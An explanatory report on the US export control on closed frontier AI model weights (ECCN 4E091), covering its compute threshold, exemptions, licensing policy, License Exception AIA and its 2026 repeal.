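# The US export control on frontier AI model weights (ECCN 4E091), its rescission, and what it would have meant for employees

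## How US export controls work and why they were extended to model weights

ECCN 4E091 was an entry on the United States' list of export-controlled goods, software and technology. It covered the weights of the most heavily trained closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer has not made them public. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created the entry in January 2025 in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed it.

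The legal framework behind ECCN 4E091 is still in force, and in June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict two models made by the AI company Anthropic. These controls can apply even within an office, because under US law a person who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague may have exported it.

### The agency, the Act and the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian items and on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs a separate system for weapons. BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. Section 1753 of the Act authorises the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, according to an otherwise unrelated BIS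 rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS can also issue rules under the Act without first asking the public for comment. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects comments.

BIS exercises these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to items in the United States, US-made items anywhere, and some items made abroad with US technology. The EAR include the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers, the E for technology, and the last three digits identify the entry. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment, and computers containing those chips are 4A090. Most ordinary goods are not on the list and can usually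 be exported without a licence.

The E in 4E091 means that BIS classed weights as technology. It could have tried to class them as software, which has the letter D. The choice mattered because the rule about sharing with foreign colleagues applies to technology and source code but not to compiled, ready-to-run software.

### Four kinds of transfer

Suppose a firm in Ohio makes a controlled machine tool. If it ships the tool to a customer in Brazil, that is an export because the tool leaves the United States. If the customer later sells the tool to a buyer in Chile, that is a reexport, from one foreign country to another, and US law still applies even though no American takes part. If the customer instead sells it to a factory across town, that is an in-country transfer, which means a new user or a new use within one foreign country.

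A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States, meaning roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a person with refugee or asylum status. For example, if an engineer at the Ohio firm is a Brazilian citizen on a work visa and a colleague shows her the controlled design drawings for the tool, the law treats that release as an export to Brazil, even though the drawings never leave the building. A deemed reexport is the equivalent release abroad, such as one made in Brazil to a Chilean.

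Sending a file abroad counts as an export, just as shipping goods does. Copying model weights from a server in Oregon to one in Norway would ordinarily be an export, and letting a foreign employee in San Francisco examine them could be a deemed export.

### Licences, licence exceptions and licensing policies

A licence is permission that BIS gives to a particular applicant for a particular transaction or set of transactions. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item's ECCN, the destination, the recipient and the use.

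A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR that lets an exporter who meets its conditions export without applying for a licence. The conditions can include paperwork, such as a written certification from the customer. The AI Diffusion Rule contained an exception for model weights, License Exception AIA.

A licensing policy sets out how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review an application from an exporter that needs a licence and has no exception to rely on. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it has a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. Case-by-case review has no default outcome. The choice of policy can determine whether any trade takes place. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of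 certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence, but they had a better chance of getting one.

A licence requirement does not by itself determine whether a transfer can go ahead. An exception may allow the transfer without an application, or BIS may be almost certain to refuse a licence.

### What model weights are

An AI model is a program that puts its input through a long series of mathematical operations. Developers design the arrangement of those operations, known as the architecture, and write it in code, but the output is close to meaningless until the model is trained. During training, developers feed the program large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm evaluates its outputs and adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how heavily each operation counts. BIS called the weights "parameters"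 in the text of ECCN 4E091, and defined the term as any value learned during training.

Once training ends, a model's weights are data that anyone with access can copy. In the preamble to the AI Diffusion Rule, which explains the regulatory text that follows, the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that this data costs far more to produce than to copy. Producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more, while storing, copying and sending them takes ordinary computer equipment. The other parts of a model are easier to obtain, since developers often document architectures and supporting code publicly, and a competitor can often reverse engineer the rest for less than a new training run would cost. Whoever copies the weights therefore gets most of what the developer paid for. They still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than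 were needed to train it.

A copy of the weights also puts the model beyond its developer's control. Customers normally use a closed model through an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. The weights stay on those servers, and the developer can build in safeguards that block, for instance, requests for help with a biological weapon. Someone who has the weights can remove these safeguards more easily. BIS therefore controlled the weights but placed no new restrictions on using models through apps and APIs.

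### Why BIS wanted to control them

BIS based the control on the expectation that the next generation of AI models would be markedly more dangerous, though it said that existing models had also "shown concerning capabilities". It cited the US intelligence community's February 2024 threat assessment for the view that AI could lower the barriers to developing weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. An April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report made a similar point about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

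The argument about theft was more specific to weights. A smuggled chip can do only so much computing, but BIS pointed out that a thief who has the weights can copy them and send them to any country immediately. After a single diversion, it would be difficult to stop them spreading further. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights and so gained permanent access to everything the model could do. As evidence that buyers would look for ways around a control, BIS cited open-source reporting that identified Chinese companies that had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was necessary. BIS was inferring that buyers would do the same with weights, which was reasonable because a file is much easier to move than a chip.

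BIS believed that sending advanced models abroad raised the risk of theft, even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. It therefore imposed a licence requirement for all countries, not just hostile states.

A flat ban, however, would have hurt the companies that the United States wanted to see ahead. BIS determined that US developers might need to build large computing clusters and store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It added that foreign firms might find valuable uses for AI that American firms would miss. These points also mattered legally, because the Export Control Reform Act treats US technological leadership as a national security interest and calls for controls tailored to core technologies.

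BIS required a licence worldwide but exempted companies from trusted countries from applying, provided they kept the weights secure. This let BIS set security terms for the places where weights were stored and gave it a legal ground for acting against companies that ignored those terms, although a licence requirement does not directly stop theft.

The reasoning holds only for models that an adversary cannot get in some other way, and BIS accepted this. It did not control published weights, and it set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because the weights of models below it were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones. BIS hoped that if the newest weights spread in stages, the government and developers would have time to study the risks of each generation and prepare safeguards before wide release. The value of that delay would depend on how far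 the controlled models stayed ahead of those that anyone could download or train abroad.

### The chip controls that came first

By January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had spent more than two years restricting the hardware used to train AI. It released the first controls on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). These required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China, and also restricted equipment for making such chips. The stated aim was to keep China's military and intelligence services from using AI in weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, described this as a "chokepoint" strategy, aimed at the points in the supply chain where the United States and its allies held a large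 technical lead.

In October 2023 BIS revised the technical thresholds and extended the chip controls to more destinations, including all of Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also restricted the supply of certain chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company took delivery. In April 2024 BIS clarified the rules, and in October it created a way for approved foreign data centres to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In December, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on, and on more chipmaking equipment.

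These measures were meant to keep even small numbers of chips away from particular countries, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule addressed large numbers of chips going anywhere. Exporters would need a licence for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS would treat three groups of countries very differently. Companies based in the United States or 18 listed allied countries could generally keep buying without a licence once they had certified that they would follow certain rules. BIS would continue to presume denial for D:5 countries and Macau. For the remaining countries, which made up most of the world, BIS proposed to ration computing power, measured in units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a licence exception. Above that, BIS would presume approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, and then refuse.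 The national limit was equivalent to about 165,000 chips at 4,800 TPP each, one of the levels at which the strictest controls began, or fewer chips of any faster model. Data-centre operators could apply for a special status with separate and larger limits, but a US operator with the worldwide version of that status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

The controls on chips and on weights depended on each other, because a country subject to only one of them might still get a frontier model, either by training its own or by obtaining a finished one. Gibson Dunn noted that the earlier restrictions had pushed Chinese companies towards renting computing power in data centres abroad. BIS tried to close that route by making foreign buyers promise not to rent any outside company enough capacity to train a model of the controlled kind.

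### Timeline

- 13 January 2025: BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), and the rule took legal effect. Most of the duties in it did not yet bind anyone.
- 15 January 2025: the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. This started the 120 days that companies had to prepare, as explained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.
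- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department, now under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule. Enforcement staff had instructions not to apply it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
- 15 May 2025: the date for compliance passed without enforcement. ECCN 4E091 remained in the EAR.
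- 12 June 2026: the government ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, its own employees among them, from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as the company reported in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- 30 June 2026: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew those restrictions, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.
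- 19 November 2026: BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, and ECCN 4E091 with it, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal took effect the same day, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirmed in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

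## Deciding whether a model was covered: the training threshold and the exemption for published weights

To determine whether ECCN 4E091 covered a model, a company had to count the calculations used to train it. The entry published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied to "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". Three technical notes explain how to count operations, and Notes 1 and 2 exclude some models from the control. The preamble describes a few of these provisions differently, but the entry prevails because it is the regulation.

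### Counting operations

The parameters that BIS controlled include biases as well as weights. Biases are learned numbers that a model adds to its intermediate results.

The count includes the mathematical operations used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and in "any subsequent training", but not the work of collecting and curating the data. BIS told companies to include every operation in every relevant layer of the model, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This probably means that the count depends on the model's design, so a company could not lower it by pointing to how its chips did the arithmetic.

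BIS illustrated the method with a single-layer model. If each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs, the layer has N = I × O weights. On the forward pass, when the model produces an output, it does one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2N operations. On the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates how each weight should change, which takes twice as many operations, or 4N. Training on one piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and training on D pieces takes 6ND.

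Real language models have many layers of a more complicated kind, but the same formula gives a good estimate. N is then the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model reads in training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the large open model of the time, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the research institute Epoch AI's figure and is 38% of the threshold. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

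A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Putting all 235 billion into the formula would give a figure more than ten times too high.

Training after the first stage also counts. The technical notes mention fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data) but not reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever earned a good score. Reinforcement learning is plainly subsequent training, so the adjustments to the weights count. It is less clear whether the operations used to generate the attempts count. A model may write many answers for each adjustment, and a company might have argued that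 this only collects data. The argument looks weak, since BIS told companies to count the operations for "all steps" of the later training process. BIS also wrote a separate provision for data that models generate.

### Training on the output of other models

Without that provision, a company could have stayed under the threshold by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the output of a large one. Technical Note 3 applies when more than ten percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data generated by a single model. The company must then add the operations used to generate that data to the trained model's total. If the generating model's weights are unpublished, the company must also add all the operations used to train the generating model.

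Suppose a company trains a closed model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. A fifth of those tokens, 3 trillion, are the unpublished output of a larger closed model with a trillion parameters, which took 2.1 × 10^26 operations to train. Because a fifth is more than ten percent, the company has to add the operations used to train the larger model and those used to generate the tokens. Generation needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it adds 6 × 10^24. The total is about 2.2 × 10^26, and the small model falls under the control. If the larger model had been open, the company would have added only the operations used for generation, and the total would have been 1.2 × 10^25.

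Some of BIS's counting rules stop companies from splitting up a model's training total, and others keep that total from being inflated. Different checkpoints (saved versions) and fine-tuned variants of a model count as one model. If a company used several closed models to generate its training data, it adds the training operations of only the most heavily trained one. No operation counts twice. If a company uses model A to train B and C, and then uses B and C to train D, the operations used to train A count only once toward D's total.

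The provision still left gaps. A company could spend 10^24 operations training Llama 3.1 405B on the output of a closed frontier model and add nothing to its count for the closed model, because 10^24 would be less than three percent of the total. A company that bought its data through another developer's API would also have no way of knowing how many operations had gone into that developer's model, and BIS did not explain in the entry how to estimate the number.

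### Weights that anyone can download

Under Note 1, the entry did not cover published weights, however many operations were used to train them. The definition of "published" comes from an older, more general provision in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified technology or software counts as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The EAR then does not apply to it, apart from special cases for encryption software and for files used to make guns. The provision's examples include open libraries, unrestricted subscriptions, conferences that the interested public can attend, and public websites, where weights are usually published.

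The phrase about further dissemination matters because many developers attach a licence to their open models. Epoch AI's database separates open models with no restrictions from those with restrictions on use, such as Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot. A licence that only forbids certain uses still lets people pass the weights on, so those weights would probably count as published. Weights might not count as published if the licence forbade people to pass them on, or if only approved researchers could download them.

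The definition also extends to some material that is not public yet. An author can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to journal reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if they accept it. The list does not name model weights, although it ends with "some other representation of knowledge". A developer on the point of an open release might have relied on this to share weights early, but it would have been a risky reading without confirmation from BIS. (Whether weights leaked by an employee would count as published is a question for a later section.)

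Under the exemption, a company that had trained a closed model well past the threshold could publish the weights online without a licence, even though it needed a licence or an exception to send them to a single firm in Britain. BIS accepted this "for now". It knew of no open model above 10^26 operations, and judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had kept their algorithmic advances secret. It also saw benefits in open weights. Small research groups used them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies had built many of the best translation applications on them, and independent researchers could examine their risks. BIS said the government would keep watching open models and consider acting if the risks grew.

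### A threshold that could rise

BIS saw little point in guarding a closed model if an adversary could download a better one, so in Note 2 it allowed the threshold to rise. The procedure starts with the most advanced published model from any country, as judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The next step is to estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate is exempt. The estimate matters only when it is above 10^26, because the entry's heading does not cover models trained with fewer operations than that.

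BIS added that the figure should not fall as algorithms improve. Otherwise, a company could have exported a model without a licence in March but needed one for the same model in June because someone had published a better training method.

A company could classify its own model only on the basis of BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, not its own estimate. If neither had been published, the company had to ask BIS for a classification.

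Note 2 compares the number of operations used to train models, not their capabilities. BIS's preamble nevertheless described it as exempting closed models that are "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised it in similar terms. The two tests can give opposite answers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's closed model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, while Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Kimi K2.5 has 148.2 and Grok 4 has 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

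If Kimi K2.5 is stronger than Grok 4, the preamble's description would have exempted Grok 4. The entry, however, depends on how many operations it takes to match Kimi K2.5. That number should be near 5.8 × 10^24, far below 10^26, so the threshold would have stayed at 10^26 and Grok 4 would have remained controlled. The estimate could be higher if Moonshot had kept its most efficient methods to itself, since only published methods count, but it would have to be 17 times higher to raise the threshold.

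Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open models have trailed the most capable closed ones by an average of four months. Under the preamble's version, a typical frontier model would therefore have stopped being controlled within months of its release, whereas under the entry's version it might have stayed controlled indefinitely.

### Closed models built on published ones

Many companies train an open model further and don't publish the result. Note 1 exempts such a model if the additional training stays within the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2". The law firm Perkins Coie gives the same two figures in its summary. The preamble gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the entry prevails over the preamble.

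The 25% is better read as a percentage of the estimate in Note 2 than of the operations used to train the open model. The wording is ambiguous because the entry has both a Technical Note 2, which defines "operations", and a Note 2, which contains the estimate of the training operations needed to match the best published model. But BIS uses "Note 2 to the ECCN" in the preamble for the provision on the rising threshold, and the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of 10^26. On this reading, the fixed limit would apply while the threshold stayed at 10^26, and the percentage would apply once the estimate passed it, so the allowance for fine-tuning would rise with the threshold.

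The choice between the two readings made no difference for the open models of January 2025. A quarter of the operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 10^25, which was below the fixed limit on either reading.

A model that goes over the limit loses the exemption, but it is controlled only if it also meets the 10^26 test. The company has to apply that test to all of the training, including the part that the open model's developer did. The following cases show how the provisions combine. All the models except Llama 3.1 405B are invented.

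| Model | Total operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Not covered: published, and below the threshold |
| Closed model with 700 billion parameters and 23 trillion tokens (9.7 × 10^25), plus reinforcement learning (5 × 10^24) | 1.02 × 10^26 | Covered |
| Closed fine-tune of Llama, 1 × 10^25 added | 4.8 × 10^25 | Not covered: within the fine-tuning limit |
| Closed fine-tune of Llama, 4 × 10^25 added | 7.8 × 10^25 | Not covered: over the limit, but below the threshold |
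| Closed fine-tune of Llama, 7 × 10^25 added | 1.08 × 10^26 | Covered |
| Closed fine-tune of an open model that took 1.5 × 10^26, 2 × 10^25 added | 1.7 × 10^26 | Not covered: within the fine-tuning limit |

The control would have covered the 700-billion-parameter model only because of the reinforcement learning that followed pre-training. Note 2 would not have exempted the model, because matching the best open model of the time took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

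The exemption for fine-tuned models makes no difference in the Llama cases, because the models within the limit are below the threshold anyway. It matters only for an open model trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because only then can the permitted extra training bring the total above 10^26. No open model was known to be that large in January 2025. BIS included the exemption for future models, so that a company making modest changes to a very large open model would not need a licence to send its own version abroad.

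### Which models passed the threshold

The rule probably covered no model that any company had released when BIS published it in January 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its dataset above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, which came out that February. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. Companies may have had larger models that they had not announced.

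The next candidate was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, a week after the compliance date. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated that its training took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but called the figure speculative and thought the true number was likely between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could have been on either side of the threshold. Grok 4 followed in July, and as of September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

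The number of models that had passed the threshold by late 2026 is harder to estimate, because developers have mostly stopped disclosing the details an outsider would need. Epoch AI's table has no estimates for leading closed models of 2026 such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high one of 80. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It would be surprising if most of the best closed models of 2026 were still below the threshold, but only the developer can be sure about any particular model.

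The open models with published estimates took well below 10^26 operations to train. Apart from Llama 3.1 405B, the strong open models in Epoch AI's table took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24, so none of them would have raised the threshold. The best open models of 2026 may be larger. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranks companies by the peak performance of their models, and places Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 directly after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. There is no public estimate of Kimi K3's training compute. It would have raised the threshold only if nobody could match it with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is 17 times the figure for Kimi K2.5. That is not impossible, but Moonshot has fewer resources than the largest US developers, and export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is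 changing the race* notes.

### Is training compute a good stand-in for danger?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to control dangerous capabilities, but it based the threshold on training compute, the number of operations used in training, which it called a "reasonable proxy" for performance. Researchers disagree about whether a developer should spend additional compute on more parameters or on more data, but BIS found a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance if the architecture stays the same. Compute also makes compliance easier because developers budget it before they start training. A company could therefore tell in advance whether the control would apply to a model, whereas it could not know the model's test scores until after training.

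Epoch AI's work provides some independent evidence that benchmark scores track training compute, though loosely. When a developer does not disclose enough detail, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. On models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was more than four times too high. Epoch AI also had to restrict the comparison to models that used their compute efficiently, because the amount of compute needed to reach a given score keeps falling.

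That decline is the most serious problem for a fixed threshold. The table below lists Epoch AI's estimates in order of release. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 |
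| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth as many operations as training GPT-4, but the newer model scores 20 points higher. Only Grok 4 passes the threshold of 10^26 operations, although GPT-5 scores a little better with about an eighth of the compute. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but GPT-5's actual figure would have to be 50% higher than estimated to reach the threshold. If the estimates are roughly right, a company could have sent GPT-5's weights abroad without a licence under 4E091, while xAI would have needed a licence or an exception for Grok 4.

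BIS had a partial answer to this, since its claim was about models with the same architecture, and a company with a great deal of compute can adopt efficient methods too. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and regards the shortage of compute as a huge handicap for such companies. The open models' average lag of four months suggests that greater resources still give companies a lead, though a short one. This supports using compute as a rough guide to who is ahead at a given moment, but it does not show that a model becomes dangerous at any particular number of operations, because models trained with fewer operations keep getting better.

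Reasoning models raise a different difficulty, because they use compute to work through a problem at length before answering, and none of that compute counts as training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Developers had found they could get comparable improvements from reasoning at a tiny fraction of the cost. Epoch AI does not estimate reasoning models' compute from benchmark scores, since the usual relationship between the two may not hold.

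Three points weaken this objection. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason counts towards the threshold, and Transformer found that the cost of this training was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. The fall in pre-training was also partly due to a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that a run of 10^27 operations would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and he expected no new run of that size until 2027. Anyone who stole a reasoning model would also need a lot of chips to get the most out of it, and those were under a separate control. Even so, the entry would have treated a model that reasons well the same as one that hardly reasons at all if both took the same number of operations to train.

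BIS addressed the distillation objection most directly, through the provision on synthetic data. That provision works against a company that makes a small closed copy of its own large model and tries to export the copy. It does much less about a competitor abroad who collects a model's answers through an API and trains on them. The rule did not restrict API access, so some of a model's abilities could leave the country without anyone exporting the weights. The competitor's own model might fall under the rule if US technology went into the chips that trained it. But the competitor would add nothing to its count of training operations for the copied answers if training on them took no more than ten percent of those operations, or if somebody had already published the answers.

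A general threshold can also miss specialised models. In the preamble, BIS gave the example of a model that learns from data on chemical compounds or biological sequences and helps non-experts design weapons. Epoch AI searched for biology models in mid-2025 and found no publicly disclosed model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so the entry would have covered none of the models it found, regardless of what they could do.

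BIS used a combined benchmark score to identify the best open model, but such a score can also hide differences in particular abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, a longer lag than on the general index. An open model could therefore match the best closed models overall and still be well behind them in hacking, one of the abilities that worried BIS most.

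BIS said it would consider better measures if they became available. The number of models alone would soon have made some change necessary. Epoch AI projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2030, and argued that regulators who use compute thresholds would have to either handle very many models or raise the threshold over time. Note 2 could have raised the threshold only if open models came to need more compute. By available estimates they have needed less, with DeepSeek-V3.2 using roughly a ninth of the operations that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and Kimi K2.5 roughly a seventh.

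## Deciding whether a transfer needed a licence: destinations, exceptions and models trained abroad

A company whose model fell under ECCN 4E091 had to assess each planned transfer of the weights separately. Its compliance officer needed to know which company would receive the weights, where that company and its ultimate parent were headquartered, and where the recipient would store them, all of which mattered much more than whether the sender was American.

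### A licence requirement for every country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export or reexport covered weights, or to transfer them within a foreign country, whatever the destination. The requirement was in § 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR, among the "regional stability" controls. The standard control of this kind requires no licence for Australia, Canada or the United Kingdom, according to eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, but exporters of weights needed a licence or an exception even for those three countries.

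A second control, on anti-terrorism grounds, applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea. The officer also had to check part 744 of the EAR, which restricts exports to particular companies and people, and exports for particular uses.

BIS exempted many releases to employees from the licence requirement (see the next section). Moving weights from one US company to another inside the United States was not an export unless a foreign person gained access to them.

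### How BIS would have reviewed an application

The review policy for model weights was in § 742.6(b)(14), but BIS gave the wrong reference twice. In its provision on models made abroad, it cited § 742.6(b)(10), which covers chips. In the preamble, it cited § 742.6(a)(12), which in the codified regulations deals with exports to Pakistan.

The mistake could have led a company to expect approval when BIS would presume denial. If a buyer in India wanted weights, for example, BIS would presume denial under (b)(14). Under (b)(10), BIS would presume approval for the same buyer until India reached its quota of computing power, but that policy applies only to a list of chips and related products that does not include ECCN 4E091, and a quota of computing power makes no sense for a file of weights.

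Lawyers also disagreed about which applications the presumption of denial covered. The website Trade Compliance Resource Hub said BIS would apply it to every application for weights. Gibson Dunn wrote that BIS would presume approval for the listed allied countries and denial for all others, and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* said the same. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) also limited the presumption of denial to destinations not on the list.

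The disagreement comes from the preamble, where BIS contradicted itself. On one page it said it would presume denial for "every license application involving the model weights" of the most advanced models. On the next page it limited that presumption to destinations not on the list and said it would presume approval for those that were.

Paragraph (b)(14) of the regulation set a presumption of denial only for end users "headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, outside of" the listed countries, so BIS would not have presumed denial for everyone. A presumption of approval for companies from the listed countries appears only in the preamble, which does not have the force of the regulation.

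The promise is still good evidence of what BIS meant to do, because BIS cited (b)(14) by its correct number when making it. The sentence about denying every application came with the reference to the paragraph on Pakistan. A company from a listed country could reasonably have expected approval, but no rule required BIS to grant it.

The regulation also differs from the summaries on which location determined whether denial was presumed. In the preamble, BIS used the destination of the weights, as WilmerHale did, but in the regulation it used the headquarters of the company receiving them. Under the regulation, BIS would have presumed denial if a Singaporean company wanted to keep weights in its data centre in France, even though France is on the list. The presumption would not have applied to a French company that wanted to keep them in Singapore.

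Read literally, (b)(14) did not apply a presumption of denial to a French company that wanted to store weights in China. BIS would almost certainly have refused the licence anyway, since the control was meant to keep these models out of countries like China.

To overcome a presumption of denial, an applicant would probably have had to show that the recipient was unlikely to divert the weights and had adequate security, because BIS said it needed to examine those points. A licence for weights would generally have lasted four years, compared with one year for advanced AI chips.

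### License Exception AIA

License Exception AIA would have let many companies from the United States and 18 partners receive weights without applying for a licence. BIS described it as the only exception available for ECCN 4E091. The partners were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland.

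BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and where it expected companies to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The list left out some close US partners, including Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union. Gibson Dunn attributed these omissions to BIS's view that their governments had not yet adopted comparable controls on chips and computing power.

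The terms for weights are in paragraph (a)(3) of eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. An exporter could send covered weights without applying for a licence on three conditions:

- The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in a listed country.
- The recipient was located outside Macau and the D:5 countries.
- The recipient would store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security standards.

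The exception did not depend on the exporter's nationality. Under the regulation, an Indian developer could have used it to send weights to a French customer. Gibson Dunn described it differently, as an exception for exports "by companies headquartered in the United States and allies". The regulation and Gibson Dunn's description give the same result when a company moves weights between its own data centres, because it is then both exporter and recipient.

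Read literally, the "or" in the headquarters condition would admit a company with its headquarters in Dublin and a parent in Shanghai. BIS ruled this out in the preamble, saying that exporters could not use the exception for a company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in a country not on the list. The preamble can help explain an ambiguous phrase, and (b)(14) presumes denial for companies with such parents, so a careful officer would have treated the Dublin company as ineligible.

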